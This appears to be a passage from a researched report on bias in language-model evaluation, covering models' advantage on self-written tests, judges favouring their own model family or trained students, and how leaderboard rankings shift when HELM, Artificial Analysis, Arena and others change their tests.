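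Phang and colleagues found similar signs in tests that people had written to defeat a particular model. In two rounds of the ANLI benchmark, people wrote questions to defeat RoBERTa-Large, a model from Meta. Most models scored at chance on these questions, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance. The team had only two such benchmarks to study, so they drew weaker conclusions about tests written this way.

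### Tests that models write themselves

Language models tend to do better than their rivals on questions they wrote themselves. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, write tests of mathematics and language understanding. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, to account for differences in test difficulty, and compared this ratio on the model's own test with its ratio on a human-made benchmark.

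On average, the ratio was 0.103 higher on the model's own maths test and 0.058 higher on its own language test. If the reference models averaged 60%, these increases would equal about 6.2 and 3.5 percentage points.

Most of the advantage came from mistakes in the answer key. If a model wrongly puts 12 in the key, it may give the same answer when it takes the test and be marked correct. To isolate this effect, Yuan and colleagues kept the human-written questions but used each model's own answers as the key, which raised its maths ratio by 0.092. The model's choice of topics raised the ratio by 0.025 and its writing style by 0.021. The three effects add up to more than the total advantage, so the causes must overlap. Tests such as AA-Omniscience, whose answers come from published sources, should be less affected by mistakes in the key.

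The human-made benchmarks were an imperfect standard because some of the models had probably seen them in training. This would have raised those models' scores on the human-made tests and hidden some of the advantage they had on their own tests.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, let models both write the test and grade it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the text ranked the translations. The table shows average ranks, where 1 is best and ties are possible:

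| Model ranked | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Gemini ranked itself 0.26 places higher than the other two models ranked it on average, GPT 0.29 places higher and Claude 0.55 places higher.

To separate the effect of writing the texts from that of grading the translations, the team replaced the model graders with an automatic translation metric. The advantages fell to 0.12 for Gemini, 0.24 for GPT and 0.09 for Claude, so grading accounted for most of Claude's advantage but little of GPT's. When the models graded translations of human-written texts, each ranked itself 0.30 to 0.44 places higher than its rivals ranked it. GPT's gap was larger on these texts than on its own, so the biases from writing and grading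 do not simply add up.

The models wrote repetitively in languages they handled poorly, and each translated its own odd phrasing better than the other models did. Keeping only the most varied quarter of the texts reduced the advantage a model had on texts it wrote. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, no model's advantage was more than about 0.15 places.

Xu and colleagues also tested ordinary chatbot prompts and describe the bias as near zero in English and Korean. That is true for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places higher in both languages, much as it did in Bemba. The study included only three models, so it cannot establish how far such an advantage extends to other models in the same family as the one that wrote the questions.

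### Judges that favour their own family

Graders have little room for favouritism when a question has an exact answer. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues read 300 answers graded by a ChatGPT model and disagreed with only two grades. On open-ended questions, a model judge typically compares two answers and picks one as better.

A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. To allow for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgments of their quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses only questions the judge got wrong. It compares how often the judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. The second model is needed because judges make more mistakes on hard questions, whoever wrote the answers.

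In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. They used four open-weight model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. No judge was given its own answers, so the study measured preference for answers from other models in the judge's family.

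A simpler comparison would have been misleading. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than other families' answers, which looks like strong bias, while the Yi judge showed no preference for Yi. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Comparing judges on the same family's answers gives a different picture (the last column uses unrounded figures):

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three | Difference (points) |
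|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The average difference was 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. This difference could still reflect quality if each judge detected real strengths in models from its own family that the other judges missed. To check this, two people compared answers without knowing which models had written them. Adding their verdicts to the analysis did not weaken the family effect. But they agreed on only 66.5% of the pairs, so this check could miss small differences in quality.

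Familiarity may explain part of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to this text as to other text. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, but the reduction does not prove that familiarity caused the preference.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. It ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points across 72 versions of the analysis, and leaving out the Qwen judge reduced it from 6.7 to 3.7 points. The judges also changed their choice in 55.4% of comparisons when the order of the answers changed. Awuni and colleagues counted these cases as ties, which removes the effect of order but hides any family preference in them.

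Not every study finds favouritism. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated their own and one another's selections. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections especially highly, but nearly every other judge also gave them especially high ratings. After controlling for quality and excluding two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad, the researchers found no significant preference for a judge's own work. An analysis of all ten also found none on average, though the judges varied a great deal. These results concern a model's own work and a different task, so they do not directly contradict the family effect, but they suggest that it may not appear with every set of judges.

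### Judges that favour their students

A judge may also favour models from other families if they were trained on its answers. Developers often train models on text written by a stronger model, which may later serve as the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage* with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team then took a Mistral model and a Qwen model and trained a separate copy of each on every set of answers. The three original models judged the newly trained ones against one another.

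The team's leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on the same pair of students. For each student, it calculates the percentage by which the win rate from the student's own teacher exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates, then averages this percentage across the two students. Because both judges grade the same answers, a difference in quality alone would not produce a positive score.

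The score was 23.6% for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. If the two students were equally good, each would win about 62% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other teacher. The score was also high for the students of Llama and Gemini (16.4%), but it was about zero for those of GPT-4o and Llama, perhaps because these two teachers rated similar answers highly. The Qwen students showed the same pattern.

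More distant relationships produced smaller scores in the GPT and Gemini comparison:

| Judge's relationship to the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series (GPT-4 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (GPT-3.5 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student) | 2.8% |

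The last result may be low partly because the older judges were weaker and noticed fewer differences of any kind.

Leakage rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and the team found no share small enough to be safe. The score fell to 5.2% when the teacher only chose between pairs of answers instead of writing them.

The judges could not reliably recognise their students' writing, but a small classifier trained for the purpose identified the teacher 82.4% of the time, so the writing did contain detectable patterns. In a later test, having another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic patterns reduced the GPT and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges' preferences were weakest on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and stronger on writing and programming.

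### Mixed panels, exclusions and human checks

A panel with judges from several families dilutes each judge's preference for its own family. If one judge in four gives its own family an extra 6.7 points, that family's average rises by about 1.7. These gains partly cancel when every competing family has a judge, but a family without one is still at a disadvantage. A panel of GPT, Claude and Gemini judges, for example, could be fair among those three but not to Qwen.

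Pooling works much the same way for model-written questions. In *Silencer*, combining tests from three models left an average self-bias of 0.031, and combining tests from seven left 0.008. Having the models paraphrase one another's questions and correct one another's answer keys helped much less than pooling did.

An evaluator can instead exclude judges from either competitor's family. This removes direct family preference, but different judges then grade different pairs of models. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, removing one family from a balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of the outcomes. Exclusion by family also doesn't account for models trained on another family's answers. For example, a GPT-4o judge may favour a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers. Developers rarely disclose enough about their training data for an evaluator to identify such models.

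Human judgments can reveal bias whatever its source. Li and colleagues collected existing human judgments of comparisons between GPT-4's students and other models. GPT-4 wrongly chose its student more often than it wrongly rejected it, by a gap of 17.8 points. Changing the judge's instructions or paraphrasing the answers did not reduce the gap, but adjusting the verdicts using a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3 points.

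A human check needs to be large enough to detect biases of this size. With 100 pairs of answers, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so an advantage of 6.7 points could easily go unnoticed. With 900 pairs, the standard error falls to 1.7 points. Human judges have biases too, such as the preferences that Arena's style control adjusts for.

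## How public leaderboards changed when their contents changed

Public leaderboard operators keep replacing old tests with harder ones, usually because the best models have come close to full marks. Many models appear both before and after a change, so anyone can check whether their ranking changed. But operators rarely change only the questions, so a different ranking may have other causes.

### HELM's three sets of tests

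Stanford's team has twice replaced its original suite, now called HELM Classic. In December 2023, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a cheaper suite of ten scenarios. The team dropped passage ranking because it cost too much to run, the robustness and fairness tests because their results had closely followed accuracy, and calibration because many developers no longer released the probabilities needed to measure it. The team added scenarios on medicine, law and translation.

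The new list drops Classic's summarisation and sentiment tasks, and nine of its ten scenarios require a short or multiple-choice answer. A model family that summarised well therefore lost an advantage. GPT-4 had the highest mean win rate, but the announcement names a different best model for each of six scenarios, and those six models come from five developers. Because the best model varies so much by scenario, adding or removing a few scenarios could easily change the overall order.

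The prompts changed too. On tasks that required written answers, the prompts for GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 included an extra instruction to copy the format of the examples, because assistants tend to reply conversationally. GPT-4 Turbo still ranked below GPT-4, and Liang and colleagues attributed this to GPT-4 Turbo following instructions less well.

The later HELM Capabilities leaderboard shares no test with Lite. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm* lists the leaderboard's five tests as GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, WildBench and Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics). The team also switched from mean win rate to mean score. HELM has been in maintenance mode since 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

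Another HELM leaderboard makes it possible to separate the new rule from the new tests. Stanford CRFM (2025) published the scores of 11 models on five tasks with long documents and ranked them by mean score. Applying the old rule to the same scores, with a tie as half a win, gives a different order below first place:

| Model | Mean score (%) | Rank | Mean win rate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
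| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.0 | 2 | 0.65 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.7 | 3 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Palmyra X5 | 52.5 | 4 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.9 | 5 | 0.72 | 2 |

Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini on three of the five tasks, two of them by less than a point. GPT-4.1 mini won the other two by 4 and 9 points. Switching from the old rule to the new one therefore moves GPT-4.1 mini ahead of Llama, although neither model's answers changed.

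Stanford CRFM also compared the long-document ranking with the Capabilities ranking, which uses the same rule but different tests. The rank correlation was 0.90, but the wide range of scores (39% to 59%) probably inflates it.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis changes its index far more often. In August 2025 one version lasted a single day before the next added a test of long documents. These are the main changes since then, from the version history that Artificial Analysis publishes. The last column gives the weights of agentic or office work, coding, science and general tests:

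| Version | Taken out | Put in | Weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January 2026) | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench (programming) | GDPval-AA (professional tasks), AA-Omniscience, CritPt (physics research) | 25, 25, 25, 25 |
| 4.1 (June) | IFBench (following instructions) | Newer versions of three agentic tests | 34, 24, 24, 18 |
| 4.2 (September) | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase (long office projects), GDP.pdf (long documents) | 30, 20, 20, 30 |
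| 4.3 (September) | τ³-Banking (customer service) | AutomationBench-AA (business software), a newer Terminal-Bench | 30, 20, 20, 30 |
| 5.0 (October) | GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (long documents) | FrontierCode 2.0 (programming), Terminal-Bench-Science, revised versions of three tests | 25, 25, 25, 25 |

Version 5.0 of the index kept none of version 4.0's ten tests unchanged. Revised forms of four of them make up 45% of the weight, and tests that were not in the index in January make up the other 55%. The category weights are the same in both versions, so they don't show this change.

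Artificial Analysis gives two main reasons for the changes. The first is saturation, since tests were becoming obsolete almost as fast as models improved, according to VentureBeat. The second is gaming, which is harder when a test's questions or answers are private. Such tests carried 40% of the weight in version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) said was double their share in version 4.1. Artificial Analysis put their share at 60% in version 5.0.

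### The same models before and after

The January change reordered the leaders, moving Gemini 3 Pro from three points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 to one point behind. Aigazine reported version 3.0 scores of 73 for both Gemini and GPT-5.2, and 70 for Claude. Under version 4.0, The Decoder reported 50 for GPT-5.2, 49 for Claude and 48 for Gemini.

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved weight towards agentic work. The older scores in this table come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), except for Kimi's, which comes from lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026):

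| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 |

The top three stayed in the same order, but the gap between Claude and Gemini grew from about 4 points to 10. DeepSeek lost fewer points than the other open-weight models, so it passed Kimi and MiMo and tied MiniMax. MEO Advisors does not report effort settings, so part of DeepSeek's relative gain could come from a different setting.

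The September versions reversed the order of another close pair. On 17 August, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 led GPT-5.6 Luna by 53 to 52, according to scores noted by Willison (2026). In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gave DeepSeek 36 and Luna 38. Claude Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from one point in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026) to three.

Replacing tests that made up 15% of the weight of Artificial Analysis's index was enough to remove the lead at the top. Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra in version 4.2, but they tied at 53 in version 4.3. Astra beat Fable by 7.1 points on the new Terminal-Bench, which has a weight of 10%, so this difference amounts to 0.7 points on the index.

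Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places when each 2026 version appeared. Changing the tests mostly reordered models that were already close, as it did in the resampling experiments. The gaps between families were much less stable than their order, which matters to anyone who uses the size of a lead to judge how far ahead a developer is.

### Open-weight models and private tests

The lead of closed models over open-weight ones is the clearest example. Claude Opus 4.8 led MiniMax M3 by 6.7 points in version 4.0 and by 12 in version 4.1. With version 5.0, Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between the best closed and open-weight models had widened from 3 points to 12.

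One explanation is that developers of open-weight models had trained them harder for the old public tests, as Epoch suspects. If so, the old index was biased in favour of those models, and private tests removed the bias. Alternatively, the new tests may require long stretches of work with tools, which the closed models may simply be better at.

The June change counts somewhat against the first explanation, because the three new agentic tests were public and the gap still grew. But developers had had less time to train for those tests, so index scores cannot show whether the explanation is right. A better check would test both groups of models on public and private versions of the same kind of task.

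### What changed besides the questions

In version 4.1, Artificial Analysis also raised the agent step limit on GDPval-AA from 100 to 250 and replaced the single judge with a panel of three models. In version 4.3, it changed both the tasks and the scaffold for Terminal-Bench, so either change or both could explain a model family's gain in points.

Scores changed much less in August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that graded three tests and corrected a fourth. Most models moved by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. A similar change of graders could not explain the falls of 5 to 17 points in June and September, though other graders could have a larger effect.

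A model's score can depend heavily on how it is prompted. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% on MMLU with five ordinary examples and 90.04% with a more elaborate prompting method. Google compared the higher score with a GPT-4 score from the five-example method.

The models also change. DeepSeek V4 Pro in the June table and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 in the August table are different releases, and a careless reader could mistake the difference in their scores for an effect of the change in tests. The timing of updates also depends on how well models perform, because operators remove a test when the leading models have nearly mastered it. Removing the test takes away a strength those models share and puts more weight on tasks where they differ.

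A leaderboard operator could isolate the effect of changing the tests by running the same models on the old and new tests with one harness, then publishing both indexes for a while. If only the tests' weights change, the operator could recalculate the scores from existing answers, as in the comparison of HELM's two rules.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard and Epoch's index

In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Models had nearly saturated some of the old tests, and there were signs of contamination. Hugging Face also began rescaling scores so that random guessing earned zero. On a four-option test, this turns a lead of 3 points into a lead of 4. Rescaling therefore gives such a test a third more influence relative to one on which guessing already earned nothing, even if their official weights are equal.

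Epoch AI adds benchmarks to its Epoch Capabilities Index without retiring the old ones. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that Epoch had begun tracking nine more benchmarks in June, on topics including agentic work, cybersecurity, forecasting and physics, and another 13 since then. Seven of those 13 feed into the index.

Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together, so new data can slightly change a model's score even if nobody has retested it. Estimating them together avoids the sudden drops in the Artificial Analysis index, because a hard new benchmark gets a high difficulty rating instead of pulling scores down. But new benchmarks still change which skills Epoch AI's index rewards.

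### Missing scores

After a leaderboard operator changes its tests, many older models have no new score. Raschka (2026) keeps a gallery of 110 language models that shows their Artificial Analysis scores. On 2 November, 87 of them had a page on the Artificial Analysis site, but only 15 had a total score for version 5.0. The gallery ranks models without a score last, so a good model could drop from the top to the bottom because nobody had retested it.

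Missing results are more misleading when an evaluator averages whatever results are available, because a test missing from one model's average has zero weight for that model alone. The models' averages then cover different tests, even if the published weights are equal.

Epoch's method corrects for the difficulty of the missing tests but not for a model family's particular strengths. If a Claude model qualified for the index on four software benchmarks and a GPT model on four mathematics benchmarks, the index would compare Claude's coding with GPT's mathematics.

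Test conditions can exclude a whole group of models. For its Arabic leaderboard, Stanford CRFM turned off reasoning where possible and left out models that always reason before answering. A family made up only of such models would not appear on the leaderboard, even if its models performed well in Arabic.

### Arena's changing voters and prompts

Users supply Arena's prompts, so its contents change without an announcement. Its ranking depends on who votes, what they ask and which models they see.

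Each language's share of the votes acts as a weight in the overall ranking. If model A wins 56% of its contests with model B in English but only 42% in Chinese, it leads overall only when more than about 57% of the votes come from English conversations. A change in the mix of languages could therefore reverse the order even if neither model changed.

Arena adjusts for answer style by adding it to the statistical model that produces the ratings. In simplified form, the chance that A beats B is

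P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B + γ(x_A − x_B))))

where r is a model's rating, x measures features such as length and formatting, and γ is how much voters favour those features. Without the last term, a preference for long answers raises the rating of a model that writes at length. When Arena introduced the adjustment in August 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose, while GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell. The votes were the same, so the adjustment alone caused these changes.

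It is less clear which ranking is biased. Clear formatting helps readers, so adjusting for it may remove some real quality along with superficial appeal. The unadjusted ranking better reflects which answers voters liked.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, documented that Meta had privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Arena before a release, according to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* Singh and colleagues also argued that a few large developers received much more of Arena's data than others did, which would let them train for the kinds of prompt its users write. Arena replied that any developer could submit models for testing, and that one developer's choice to submit more did not make the process unfair to the rest, but a developer that tests more variants still has a statistical advantage.

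### How much hidden testing can inflate a score

Suppose a developer tests k equally good variants and publishes the one with the highest score. If each score has a standard error of σ and the variants' errors have a correlation of ρ, the published score is too high by an average of about

σ · √(1 − ρ) · E_k

where E_k is the average maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 variants, E_k is about 2. With a standard error of half a point, the score would be about one point too high if the errors were unrelated. At a correlation of 0.56, close to the lowest that the hidden-selection study found within 12 public model families, it would be about 0.7 points too high. Very similar variants make almost the same mistakes, so choosing the best of them gains little.

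Outsiders don't know how many variants a developer tested or how similar they were. The researchers therefore measured a published lead in standard errors, assumed a minimum correlation between the variants, and calculated the largest number of variants for which chance and selection would still be an unlikely explanation for the lead.

The leader of the first Open LLM Leaderboard was 2.61 standard errors ahead of its comparator, when about 1.64 would normally be enough for a lead to be convincing. Under the correlations the researchers considered most relevant, the lead would still be convincing with 13 to 17 hidden variants, but not with 27. On the second version of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model's lead of 3.01 standard errors remained convincing even with 27 hidden variants.

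Most leads were too small for hidden testing to matter. The researchers examined 394 cases on the first leaderboard in which one model ranked just above another developer's model. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the developer had tested only one variant. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. This analysis assumes that the questions are a random sample, and an unconvincing lead does not mean that two models are equally good.

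The study gives no evidence of how many variants any developer on those leaderboards tested. It recommends that operators ask for the number and for a record showing that the developer chose the candidates before seeing any scores.

Hidden selection also complicates comparisons between versions of a leaderboard. When a developer picks the highest-scoring of many model variants, part of that variant's lead comes from happening to suit the current questions. That part should disappear when the operator changes the questions, even if the new mix is no fairer than the old one.

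### Linking scores across versions

Artificial Analysis released a separate Progress Index alongside version 5.0 to track capability on one continuous scale. Another way to link versions is fixed-parameter calibration, which Habba and colleagues (2026) applied to language-model benchmarks. It uses item response theory to estimate the difficulties of new questions while keeping those of old questions fixed.

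Take the simplest version of the theory, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on ability minus difficulty. Suppose a model answers half of a set of old questions correctly, and each has a difficulty of 1. The model's ability is then also 1. If it gets 27% of a set of equally hard new questions right, their difficulty must be about 2, because

1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − 2))) ≈ 27%

The model's average has fallen from 50% to 27%, but its estimated ability is still 1. A later model that takes only the new questions and gets half of them right has an ability of 2, so the evaluator can compare the two models even if nobody uses the old questions again. In practice, an evaluator would use many models to estimate the new difficulties. Adding questions can change earlier models' scores in Epoch's index, but it does not change them here because the old difficulties stay fixed.

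Stanford CRFM has published difficulty estimates for the questions in 22 HELM datasets, based on 183 models and more than 78,000 questions. On one dataset about toxic comments, ranking the models by estimated ability gave the same order as ranking them by average score. Adjusting for question difficulty therefore adds little unless the models answer different questions.

The link fails if the old questions become easier for some models. If one family has trained on leaked answers, its estimated ability will be too high. Its poorer results on the new questions will then make those questions look harder than they are, which raises the score of every later model that is tested only on the new set.

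The method also assumes that the old and new questions measure the same ability. If an operator replaces exam questions with office tasks, calibration can correct for the difference in difficulty, but a model family that is better at office tasks than at exams will still move up.
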